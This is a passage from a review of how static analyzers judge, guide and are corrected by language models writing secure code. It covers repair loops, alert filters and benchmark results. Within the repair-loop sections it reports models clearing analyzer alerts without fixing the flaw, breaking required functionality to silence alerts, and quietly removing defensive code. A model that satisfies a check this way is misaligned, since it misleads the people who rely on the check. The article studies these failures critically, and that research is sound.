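The collection isn't typical of model-written code. Of the 120 confirmed flaws, 106 came from RedCode, a set of deliberately risky programs for testing coding agents, and 12 came from CyberNative, a set of vulnerable programs that language models wrote. Only 2 came from the 37 suggestions in SecurityEval, the set closest to ordinary coding tasks. Pourleyli and colleagues warn against using the overall rate to predict how often realistic code is exploitable after it passes a scan.

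They also warn that the same model proposed and confirmed the flaws, with no human check. A mistake in the first stage could easily recur in the second. For instance, the agent confirmed all 29 suggestions about weak random numbers. To confirm one, it often had to show only that the program used a non-cryptographic generator, which the model had already detected when it suggested the flaw.

### Which flaws analyzers miss

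The 120 confirmed flaws include 29 cases of weak randomness, 27 of resource exhaustion, 9 of weak password hashing, 7 of path traversal and at least 6 of missing authorization. Path traversal is a standard target for taint analysis, but the other types are harder for it to detect, for different reasons.

Detecting weak randomness depends mostly on the analyzer's rules. Python's `random` module is fine for shuffling a playlist but unsafe for generating a password-reset token, because an attacker may be able to predict its output. An existing taint engine can follow a value from `random` to wherever the program uses it. The sink is hard to define, however, because a reset token is a string like any other, and often only a variable name indicates its purpose. A pattern matcher can avoid this problem by flagging every use of `random`, but it then produces many false alarms.

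Pourleyli and colleagues report that neither tool raised any alert for CWE-338, which covers weak random-number generators. At least part of this gap is due to labelling, since Bandit reported problems elsewhere in the collection under CWE-330, a broader entry for insufficiently random values.

SHA-256 is good for checking that a file hasn't changed, but it is too fast for hashing passwords, because an attacker with a stolen database can test enormous numbers of them. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found that many programs from seven popular coding tools used SHA-256 for passwords. An analyzer could catch this with a rule that a password must not reach a fast hash function.

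Taint analysis can catch some cases of resource exhaustion. In a loop over `range(int(request.GET["n"]))`, the visitor chooses how many times the loop runs, and an analyzer can follow `n` from the request to `range`. It is harder to tell whether an earlier check on `n` sets a low enough limit, because that depends on what each pass of the loop does and how much the server can handle. Some programs exhaust a server by never finishing, and no analyzer can detect all of these without also flagging some programs that do finish.

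An off-by-one check needs arithmetic. Suppose an array `buf` has room for `n` items, numbered from 0 to `n - 1`:

```
if (i <= n)
    buf[i] = c;
```

If `i` equals `n`, the program writes just past the end of the array, so the condition should be `i < n`. A taint query that accepts any comparison between `i` and `n` as a guard treats both versions as safe, while a query that accepts no such comparison flags both. To distinguish them, the analyzer has to track the possible values of `i`, as Astrée does for control software, because tracking where `i` came from more exactly doesn't help.

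Integer overflow needs the same kind of reasoning. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran CodeQL on 90 model-written programs in which a constraint solver had found a flaw, mostly an overflow in the size of a memory allocation. CodeQL flagged none of them. A typical line is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves room for `n` integers. If the product is too large for 32 bits, it wraps around to a small number, and the program later writes beyond the memory it reserved. The researchers tested four of the memory flaws by running the code, and all four caused memory errors.

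Blain and Noiseux founded a company with a competing analyzer. CodeQL's score of 0 out of 90 makes it look worse than it is. Their solver lets `n` take any value without checking that an attacker can choose it, whereas CodeQL's overflow queries generally require a path from an untrusted source. The solver also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on a 64-bit machine the product of a positive 32-bit `n` and `sizeof(int)` doesn't wrap around.

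Other apparent misses also depend on who controls the data. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, report that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. Their example is a function that takes a shell script's name as an argument and runs the script. They count this as command injection because nothing checks the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run a script that the caller provides, and nothing in the function suggests that the caller is an attacker. If a web handler passed a visitor's text to the function, CodeQL would at least have a source to track.

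In the study by Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL found no SQL injection in any of the 567 code snippets, although 63 of them came from tasks meant to invite it. GPT-4o reported 51 cases in the same snippets. Some of those reports may be wrong, but CodeQL may also have missed real cases because many snippets are fragments of applications, and a taint query finds nothing if the request or the database connection is missing.

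### A missing permission in OpenEMR

Access control is the hardest of these flaws for taint analysis, and one of the tasks in the study by Yu and colleagues shows why. OpenEMR is open-source software for managing medical records. Before a fix in 2022, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record through a page called `add_edit_amendments.php`. The fix was a permission check at the start of the page:

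```
if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')) { exit; }
```

The task description doesn't give a model rewriting this page enough information to determine the right permission. The rest of the file checks a different permission, `'trans'`, which only affects how the form looks. Related pages that list and print amendments have no permission check. The correct permission appears in another file, `demographics.php`, where it controls a small panel on the patient's summary page.

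Yu and colleagues gave the models different parts of the project to read and collected 18 programs for each selection:

| Code or advice given to the model | Secure working programs, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Only the file being edited | 0 |
| Code chosen to help with functionality | 3 at most |
| General security advice from vulnerability databases | 1 |
| Code on the path from the web form to the database | 6 |
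| Relevant code chosen by experts | 12 |

Models given general security advice tended either to check only that the user had logged in, which doesn't stop the attack, or to require administrator access, which locks out the clinicians who need the page. Even when the models had the relevant code, four programs checked the permission only after processing the request.

The paper doesn't give CodeQL's or Joern's results on these programs. But an ordinary taint query can't distinguish the secure versions from the insecure ones, because the user's text is supposed to reach the database and the data flow is the same in both. The versions differ only in whether the right check runs first.

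A static analyzer can verify that a program checks for the right permission before it writes to the database, but someone has to supply the rule, however precise the engine is. Given the rule "no change to an amendment without the `amendment` permission", the analyzer could examine every path to the database write and reject any that skips the check or performs it too late. It would catch the programs that check only for a login and the four that check too late.

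However, flow analysis did help by showing the language model the correct permission. The selection that led to 6 secure programs came from CodeQL and Joern models, which traced the request from its form to the database write and collected the checks along the way.

Results varied most on the OpenEMR access-control task, but the others were also difficult. Across all 25 access-control tasks, models that saw only the file being edited wrote secure, working code 2% of the time.

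### Scoring models by their alerts

Many studies use static analyzers to measure how secure a model's code is. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on secure code generation from leading software-engineering venues in 2025. Eight scored the code with static tools, and four of those included no manual inspection. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that static analysis is also widely used as a reward signal for secure code generation.

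Some studies still use a static analyser's findings to decide whether code is vulnerable. *The Language of Security* (2026), which studies how prompt wording affects security, counts a snippet as vulnerable if CodeQL's default queries report anything. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human-written and AI-generated code using Semgrep's findings alone.

Such studies measure the share of programs that the analyzer flags, which is the denominator of the precision formula, *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

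CodeQL flagged 20% of the GPT-4o programs as vulnerable, about half the true share of 39%. Semgrep flagged 40%, which is close to the true share only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It missed about 194 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 safe ones, which together make up more than a third of the programs.

A biased measure can still rank models correctly if recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for every model, but the measured differences between them will be too small. With CodeQL's figures, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as a gap of about 2.3 percentage points.

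The bigger problem is that recall can differ between models. Suppose two models each write code with flaws in 39% of programs, and CodeQL has a recall of 34% on the first model's code. The second model makes more mistakes with permissions and array bounds, which CodeQL misses more often, so recall on its code is only 14%. If the false-alarm rate is the same for both, CodeQL flags 20% of the first model's programs and 12% of the second's, making the second model look much safer even though its code is equally vulnerable.

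Yu and colleagues ranked 13 ways of choosing which project code a model sees, once by analyzer alerts and once by exploits. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some methods ranked well by alerts even though the defensive patterns in their code didn't stop the attack.

The choice of rules can also decide a ranking. Morkonda and colleagues counted vulnerabilities in 81 Python snippets from each of seven coding tools. They used CodeQL for six types of flaw and GPT-4o for six others that CodeQL's queries hadn't found. Of the 995 vulnerabilities, 381 were exposures of sensitive information, mostly because the code left a web framework's debug mode on. Removing that one type changes the order considerably:

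| Coding tool | All vulnerabilities | Without exposed information |
|---|---|---|
| CodeWhisperer | 98 | 63 |
| watsonx | 120 | 103 |
| Phind-70B | 148 | 82 |
| Perplexity | 148 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 150 | 88 |
| Gemini | 158 | 94 |
| Claude 3 | 173 | 89 |

IBM's watsonx drops from second best to worst. Debug mode is a risk if it reaches production, so there is no reason to ignore it completely. But the same data can support ranking watsonx's code as safer or less safe than Claude 3's, depending on how much weight debug mode deserves.

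Counting alerts can also make broken code look secure. In one example from Dai and colleagues, a method intended to make a model's code safer left only the import lines and an empty function declaration, which passed every security check.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much static analyzers overestimate the security of code produced by three methods meant to make it safer. For one of them, PromSec, CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs secure, but 60% of them didn't work and only 13.3% passed the functional and security tests. The paper concludes that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That conclusion is unfair because the analyzers aren't designed to check whether a program works. The mistake is to treat "no alert" as success without also running functional tests.

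*SecDrift* (2026) reports a "vulnerability rate" based on Bandit and Semgrep, but explains that this rate is the share of programs with an alert and does not establish that those programs are exploitable. Bandit also flagged every program that Semgrep flagged, so Semgrep identified no additional programs.

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) also treats CodeQL's results as a proxy. Its researchers inspected 40 programs by hand, 20 with alerts and 20 without. Inspecting both groups is sensible because it can reveal false alarms and misses, but 40 programs are too few to correct a vulnerability rate. If the error rates resembled CodeQL's on the GPT-4o programs, labeling 20 random programs from each group would give an estimated vulnerability rate of 39%, plus or minus about 17 percentage points. With 200 from each group, the margin would be about 5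 points.

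## Experiments that feed alerts back to the model

In a repair loop, a language model writes a program, an analyzer scans it, and the model receives any alerts and rewrites the code. The scanning and rewriting repeat until the analyzer raises no alerts or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

The loop takes little human effort because nobody has to read the alerts. But the analyzer determines both what the model should change and whether the change is good enough. If it is wrong about a flaw, nothing else in the loop corrects the error.

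Most of the loops below use Bandit or Semgrep's audit rules, so they mainly test feedback from pattern matchers. Better data-flow analysis might give different results.

### Four ways to use an alert

*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) adds a planning step to the basic loop. In its method, Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), the model reads Bandit's report and proposes several fixes. It then tries each fix for a few rounds and stops as soon as Bandit raises no alerts.

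In their example, GPT-4 wrote a program that inserts a table name into an SQL query. Its first proposed fix was to pass the name separately, which is normally the right way to prevent SQL injection:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {}".format(table_name))   # alert
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM %s", [table_name])        # no alert
```

Bandit wouldn't flag the second line, but the query would fail because databases don't accept a table name as a separate argument. GPT-4's second proposal, a list of approved table names, would work.

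*PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) never passes the alert to the language model. If Bandit finds a problem, the method turns the program into a graph, and a small neural network alters the graph to remove the flaw. The method then converts the graph back into code and has the language model write a prompt that could have produced that code, which starts the next round.

Lunghi and colleagues introduced two methods that intervene while the model is generating code. Both run Semgrep after each completed line if the unfinished program is valid Python.

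With the first, Comment, the model announces each block of code in a comment. If Semgrep raises an alert, the method deletes everything after the latest such comment and adds a second comment containing Semgrep's message. For a program that reads XML files, the result might look like this:

```
# We will now read the uploaded XML file.
# I will avoid this issue: <Semgrep's message about the built-in XML parser>
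from defusedxml.ElementTree import parse
```

Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert to the end of the prompt with a recommended fix that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore a recommendation that conflicts with the task. If the same alert comes back, the model rewrites the program from the beginning, since an early choice, such as which package to import, may have caused the problem.

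| Method | When the analyzer runs | What the model receives | What it rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP | After each full draft | The report, then its own proposed fixes | The whole program |
| PromSec | After each full draft | A new prompt, without the alert | The whole program |
| Comment | After each line | The alert, as a comment in the code | The current block |
| Steering | After each line | The alert and a recommended fix, in the prompt | From the flagged line on |

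### Judging a repair with the tool that guided it

Alrashedy and colleagues measured FDSP with Bandit, which also guided the repairs, and with CodeQL, which didn't. GPT-4 wrote programs for 470 tasks based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow:

| What happened after the first draft | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 checked its code for a security issue and fixed what it found | 25.1% | 9.6% |
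| GPT-4 received Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

When Bandit checked the results, giving GPT-4 Bandit's report worked far better than simply asking it to look for problems. When CodeQL checked them, the two approaches differed by only about two programs in 470. FDSP's advantage over the simple request also shrank, from 83 programs with Bandit to 9 with CodeQL.

On each of two smaller sets of tasks, CodeQL flagged 10 of GPT-4's programs after FDSP and only 7 after the simple request. Bandit's alerts may have led GPT-4 to fix real flaws that CodeQL has no query for, but these figures can't show that. The researchers didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, because most of the programs depend on databases, operating systems or other services.

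The original evaluation of PromSec has a similar weakness. Nazzal and Khreishah counted the remaining flaws with Bandit and mostly compared code graphs to judge whether a program still worked as before. They ran only 20 programs on random inputs, and all 20 passed. When Tessa and colleagues ran functional tests on PromSec's output, most of the code that CodeQL had rated secure did not pass.

### The same methods with an independent judge

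Lunghi and colleagues avoid this problem by judging security separately from the analyzer that guides the model. They use the three Python benchmarks from the previous section. They judge the 140 SecEvalPlus tasks with security tests, the 84 BaxBench tasks with exploits, and the 73 RiskyPy tasks with a language model. The RiskyPy verdicts are the least reliable of the three.

The three models are DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Each wrote programs without feedback and with each of the four methods. A second version of FDSP used Semgrep instead of Bandit. The experiment also included Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own code without an analyzer, as a control to measure how much of any gain comes from having another try.

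The clearest gains were with DeepSeek on RiskyPy. The last column shows how many tokens the model wrote relative to no feedback:

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Works and has no alerts | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
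| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 88.6% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 8.5 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |

Steering increased the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. In an average run of 73 tasks, it produced about 9 more programs that were both, but about 10 fewer that worked at all. This may be a good tradeoff for a team that can discard broken programs and try again.

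Self-Refine and FDSP with Bandit also produced significant gains. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without any analyzer, less than one program per run behind Steering. The alerts therefore added little to the final result beyond what self-criticism could provide, but Steering used only 1.7 times as many output tokens as no feedback, compared with 18.3 times for Self-Refine.

Across all models and benchmarks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times the baseline's output tokens. But for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Steering took 9.6 times as long as generation without feedback, because it had to run Semgrep after each line and restart the model after each alert.

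No method significantly increased the number of programs that both worked and were secure for either Qwen model on any benchmark. Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's RiskyPy programs that were secure from 47.9% to 57.5%, but the share that worked fell from 72.6% to 57.5%. The share that were both fell slightly, from 31.5% to 28.8%. Qwen2.5-72B is five times larger and did no better with Steering. The models also differ in age and maker, so the experiment can't show why DeepSeek benefited.

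DeepSeek had no significant gain on SecEvalPlus either. The analyzers flag few of the insecure programs there, so the model receives little feedback. On BaxBench, feedback often made results much worse.

### When an alert contradicts the task

BaxBench requires applications to accept connections on every network address, but one of Semgrep's rules warns against exactly this setting:

```
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")     # required by the task, raises an alert
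app.run(host="127.0.0.1")   # no alert, but the tests can't connect
```

In 83 cases, the original application worked and this rule interrupted Steering. The model removed the required setting in 79 of them, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance.

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Under FDSP with Bandit, only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked, and none from either Qwen model did.

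This damage would have counted as progress on two common security measures. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications with a Semgrep alert fell from 34.1% to 3.6%. The share that an exploit broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, at least partly because exploits couldn't reach some of the applications.

False alarms can do more harm in a repair loop than at a gate. A developer can ignore a false alarm, but a model may break working code to clear it. The mistake may go unnoticed until deployment. For example, an application changed to accept only local connections still works when someone tests it on the same machine.

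Models don't change their code in response to every alert. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that a program builds as it runs. Many RiskyPy tasks require such requests, and DeepSeek kept them in 53% of those cases. But telling a model to ignore unsuitable alerts isn't enough, and Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out those alerts before they reach the model.

### Replacing a call and restructuring a program

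Some alerts need only a small, local repair. The model can satisfy the XML rule by replacing Python's built-in parser with `defusedxml`, which has nearly the same interface. But a calculator that uses `eval` to run whatever the user types needs a new way to read and evaluate formulas.

For each rule that interrupted Steering, Lunghi and colleagues counted how often the model made a working program secure and how often it broke the program. The table shows the first percentage minus the second, pooled over the three benchmarks:

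| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The built-in XML parser | +28 | +3 | −6 |
| `eval` | +64 | −33 | −32 |
| Commands run through a shell | −2 | −4 | −28 |

DeepSeek could usually replace `eval`, while the Qwen models often removed it and failed to adapt the rest of the program. None of the models handled shell commands well. The figures for individual rules are rough, because DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B attempted each task three times and repeated attempts at a task tend to give similar results. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a program.

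A similar pattern appears in code that developers had published. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examines Python and JavaScript files whose developers credited an AI coding tool. The researchers scanned the files with CodeQL, plus Bandit for Python and ESLint for JavaScript, and removed alerts they considered false. They then asked Copilot Chat, GitHub's coding assistant, to repair 90 snippets containing 295 weaknesses.

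Copilot Chat's built-in `/fix` command removed 19% of the 295 security weaknesses, and a request to find and fix any security weakness removed 32%. When the prompt included the analyzers' warnings, Copilot Chat removed 163, or 55% (the paper reports 55.5%).

With the warnings, the results varied greatly by type of flaw:

| Weakness | Removed |
|---|---|
| Insufficiently random values | 54 of 55 |
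| Hard-coded passwords | 12 of 12 |
| Cross-site scripting | 21 of 30 |
| Path traversal | 2 of 13 |
| Code injection | 6 of 42 |
| Command injection | 0 of 15 |
| Improper access control | 0 of 13 |

Repairing insufficiently random values often means calling a different function, but repairing path traversal, code injection and command injection usually depends on where the data comes from and what the program should accept. Copilot Chat removed only 8 of 70 of these flaws. Taint analysis is especially useful for them, so a clear description of the data's route may not be enough for a model to repair them.

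The 55% of confirmed weaknesses counted as removed are those that the analyzers no longer reported in the modified code. The researchers ran the same analyzers again, and one researcher filtered the results. They report no tests of whether the programs still worked or whether an attack would succeed.

This test counts a change as a repair even if it only hides the flaw from the analyzers or deletes the feature that contained it. The test can also count a correct repair as a failure. For example, Bandit has a low-severity rule that flags commands run without a shell, although running them that way is often the recommended repair for command injection. Some of the 15 apparent failures may therefore have been correct repairs.

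### What a clean re-scan is worth

In the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, a clean re-scan was a poor sign that security had improved. They tested four methods (FDSP, FDSP with Semgrep, Comment, and Steering) on three models and compared each of the 12 combinations with a no-feedback baseline on RiskyPy. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points, but the share of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek.

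The other ten aren't simply gains too small to detect. Seven of them were declines, one was zero, and only two were increases.

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B shows how a clean scan can lose its value. Without feedback, it wrote 53 working RiskyPy programs:

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 7 | 6 |
| Alert | 16 | 24 |

About 30% of the secure programs passed the scan, compared with 20% of the insecure ones. A clean result therefore multiplied the odds that a program was secure by about 1.5, which is weak evidence.

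After FDSP with Semgrep, 34 programs worked, and none of them had an alert. Of these, 20 were secure and 14 were insecure, so a clean result did not distinguish the secure programs from the insecure ones.

About 41% of the programs that passed the re-scan were insecure, compared with 46% of those that passed the first scan, and the samples are too small to tell the two rates apart. But a clean re-scan is weaker evidence because it no longer separates secure programs from insecure ones. Its reliability depends on the quality of the repairs, which the scan doesn't measure.

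More rounds don't solve this problem. Suppose each rewrite of a vulnerable program has a 30% chance of removing the flaw, a 10% chance of removing only the alert, and a 60% chance of removing neither. After one round, 40% of the programs pass the scan, and a quarter of those are still vulnerable. After ten rounds, more than 99% pass, but the vulnerable share of those is still a quarter.

Lunghi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the real proportions. They identified cases where a working but insecure program lost its alert under Steering and still worked:

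| Model | Became secure | Still insecure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 9 |

The last column may overstate how often an alert disappeared without a repair, because it could include programs in which the model repaired the reported flaw but the code contained another one. Even so, a clean result deserves much more trust for DeepSeek's code than for the smaller Qwen model's.

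Cao and colleagues found that ordinary-looking edits can remove a correct alert without fixing the flaw. They note that GitHub judges its own automatic fixes by whether a re-scan is clean and the tests pass.

A second analyzer helps only if it checks for different things. Bandit and Semgrep, for instance, share rules for `eval`, shell commands and XML parsing, so a program rewritten to pass one will often pass the other. Exploits and security tests are better checks, as long as the loop doesn't also use them to guide the model.

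### Tests and repeated attempts

A loop can at least reject repairs that break the program. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested a loop that gives the model up to three findings per round from Bandit and two other Python checkers. The loop keeps a revision only if the revision passes the tests given in the task and has fewer findings.

Kadam compared this loop with having the model write four separate programs, discarding those that fail the tests, and choosing the one with the fewest findings, weighted by importance. Both methods allow four calls to the model. In the table, "flagged" is the share of programs with a security finding on the Stack Overflow tasks used for FDSP. "Secure" is the share of BaxBench applications that worked and resisted the exploits.

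| Model | Flagged, first attempt | Flagged, loop | Secure, first attempt | Secure, loop | Secure, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 13.8% | 58.5% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9% | 16.1% | 26.4% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8% | 15.4% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7% | 16.5% | 30.2% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

The feedback loop cut the number of flagged programs by about two-thirds but raised the share of secure, working applications by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The two results come from different tasks, so they needn't match. The analyzer that counts the findings also includes reports from the tools that guide the loop, which favors the result for flagged programs.

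Unlike FDSP and Steering in the other experiment, this loop did not damage the BaxBench applications overall. This is likely because it checks the tests before accepting a revision, although the two experiments also used different models and analyzers. Even with this check, Gemma 4 31B's pass rate on HumanEval+, a collection of short programming problems, fell from 96% to 86%. On newer contest problems, the loop made no significant difference to correctness.

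Tests of ordinary behavior can also miss the removal of a security check. Kadam's review describes an experiment in which a model revised code repeatedly. Adding a static-analysis gate increased hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyzer's rules didn't detect when the model removed defensive code.

Choosing the best of four programs produced a higher share of secure programs than the feedback loop did for three of the four models. This method uses the analyzer only to rank finished programs. It can favor a program whose flaw the analyzer misses, but it has only four programs to choose from, and the model wrote none of them in response to an alert.

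## Using language models to correct the analyzer

In a repair loop, the language model changes the code to satisfy the analyzer. A model can also correct the analyzer's own mistakes, and researchers have tried three main ways of doing this:

| What the model does | Error it can reduce | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each alert and dismisses the false ones | False alarms | It dismisses a real flaw |
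| Names sources, sinks and library behavior | Missed flaws | Wrong labels add false alarms |
| Writes a query for a known flaw | Missed copies of that flaw | The query fits only the program it came from |

A filter receives only the analyzer's alerts, so it can't recover a flaw that the analyzer missed. CodeQL raises no alert on the handler that calls `sqltext.quote`, so a filter has nothing to review there. A language model that recognized what `sqltext.quote` does could instead supply the missing library model.

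### ZeroFalse

ZeroFalse, a filter built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, has a model judge each CodeQL alert from its data-flow route. Their OWASP example is the false alarm described earlier, in which a program puts the attacker's string into a list but reads a safe one. ZeroFalse handles it in four steps:

1. CodeQL raises an SQL injection alert, with a route from a request header to the query.
2. ZeroFalse collects the source line for each step on the route. If two consecutive steps are in the same method, it also collects the lines between them. These can include the line that deletes the list's first item, which is what makes the program safe.
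3. ZeroFalse puts the route and the code into a fixed prompt, along with 10 to 20 rules about SQL injection. The rules describe risky patterns, safe ones, and operations that people often mistake for sanitizers.
4. The model returns a verdict and a confidence level. Here it has to work out that the deletion moves the attacker's string to position 0, so position 1 holds the last safe string.

The researchers report precision and recall for finding false alarms, so their "recall" is the share of false alarms that the model dismissed. The table converts their results into the usual terms. "Real alerts kept" measures the filter's effect on recall, and "precision" is the share of the remaining alerts that are real. OpenVuln is their set of 58 alerts from seven open-source Java projects.

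| Alerts | Model | False alarms dismissed | Real alerts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | No filter | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| OWASP | Grok 4 | 85% | 99% | 95% |
| OWASP | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 99% | 95% |
| OWASP | gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| OpenVuln | No filter | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| OpenVuln | GPT-5 | 91% | 100% | 88% |
| OpenVuln | Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| OpenVuln | Qwen3-235B | 66% | 100% | 66% |
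| OpenVuln | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 100% | 56% |
| OpenVuln | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 100% | 46% |
| OpenVuln | gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 78% | 90% |

GPT-5's result on OpenVuln looks excellent, but the set has only 23 real alerts, 11 of them from one project. Even if the alerts were independent, a filter that kept all 23 could still have a true loss rate of up to about 12%. Two projects with no real alerts supply 29 of the 35 false alarms, so a filter could do well just by dismissing every alert from those two projects.

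The OWASP programs may also be too easy. In the example, the harmless strings are "safe" and "moresafe", and a comment says that the value the program reads is safe. Iranmanesh and colleagues warn that models can pick up on such hints, which production code lacks.

The prompt has a large effect, which differs between models. Switching from a simple prompt that showed only the alert and nearby code to the full prompt raised GPT-5's F1 score on OpenVuln from 0.62 to 0.96 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.62 to 0.37.

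### Memoir

Memoir, built by Guan and colleagues, starts from alerts that people have judged false. It uses a language model to record why each was false, then groups similar reasons into reusable "memories". For example, an alert may be false because the program uses the visitor's text only to choose between fixed file names, so the text never reaches the file system. For each new alert, Memoir retrieves the five most relevant memories, checks whether the same protection is present, and has the model classify the alert as real or false.

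Memoir with GPT-4o dismissed all of the roughly 125 false alarms among its test alerts from CWE-Bench-Java, which raised precision from about 5% to 100%. It also dismissed three of the six real alerts.

The paper's main score, an F1 of 98.8% for identifying false alarms, hides this loss. With so few real alerts, a filter that dismissed everything would score about 97.7%. One version of Memoir, which updated its memories without checking the updates, got that score by dismissing every alert, including all six real ones.

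The results from Tencent raise a similar concern. Memoir cut CodeQL's false alarms there from 30 to 6, and precision rose from 42% to 68%. If Memoir had kept every real alert, precision would have reached about 79%. The reported 68% implies that it dismissed about 9 of 22 real alerts. The same calculation for XCheck implies that Memoir dismissed about 230 of 277 real alerts, a loss so large that the before and after figures may not be comparable. Guan and colleagues don't report how many real alerts were lost, but they warn that higher precision doesn't show that real alerts were kept. For high-risk uses, they recommend using Memoir to aid expert review, not replace it.

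### How often models dismiss real bugs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, provide a better test, with 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, of which 40 are confirmed bugs. They compared two filters in which the model makes the decision. BugLens leads the model through a structured analysis, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can search the whole kernel source. They also ran Codex with an added instruction to avoid dismissing real bugs. Their own system, EVIDENT, leaves the decision to a static analyzer. All the results below use GPT-5.5:

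| Filter | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 | Precision of the remaining warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |

The model's judgments were better than chance. Codex dismissed 142 warnings, including 18 real bugs, while a random 142 would have included about 28. But losing 11 to 18 of 40 known bugs is a serious drawback in a security check, especially since EVIDENT reached similar precision without losing any.

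The extra instruction was worthwhile because it kept Codex from discarding seven bugs and left only one more false alarm to review. Codex still wasn't safe to use as an automatic filter.

One bug shows how a convincing explanation can be wrong. This is a simplified version of the code, from an audio driver:

```
 1  int items[16];
 2  if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;     // value is a 64-bit long
 3  int n = value;                      // n has only 32 bits
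 4  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
 5      items[i] = input[i];
```

The check on line 2 fails to keep the loop within the array if an attacker sends a large negative number, which passes because it is less than 16. Line 3 then keeps only the lowest 32 bits. If `value` is −(2³² − 17), `n` becomes 17, and the loop writes to `items[16]`, just past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and a human reviewer both missed this bug.

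### Letting an analyzer make the decision

A single attack can confirm a bug, but a warning is correctly dismissed only if no possible execution triggers the error. A sound analyzer can prove this, but analyzing a whole kernel precisely enough is usually impractical. EVIDENT therefore has a language model write a harness, a small C program that sets up the driver's data and calls the code in question. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyzer for C, then examines the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva proves that the reported error can't occur in the harness.

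A mistake in the harness could still hide a bug. If the model assumes that `value` is between 0 and 16, Eva will correctly find no error in the harness, even though the real driver has one. EVIDENT tries to prevent this by making the model give each numeric input the full range of its type. It also checks that:

- the harness doesn't narrow an input before calling the driver
- Eva reaches the operation that the warning is about
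- the harness doesn't skip part of the reported route

When the model could choose the input values and EVIDENT ran no checks, the system dismissed 9 of the 40 bugs. Requiring full ranges cut this to one, and adding the checks cut it to zero. The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the finished harnesses and Eva's results and let it make the final decision. It dismissed four bugs that Eva had kept and slightly fewer false alarms than Eva did. For three of those four bugs, it made a mistake about how C handles integers.

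EVIDENT dismissed no confirmed bugs with any of the four models tested, though weaker models dismissed fewer false alarms. With GPT-5.5, model usage cost about $0.50 per warning, and a case took about 10 minutes.

EVIDENT's three checks target common mistakes and don't prove that the harness preserves every dangerous execution. The researchers also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, using harnesses from a different model, so EVIDENT could perform worse on new warnings.

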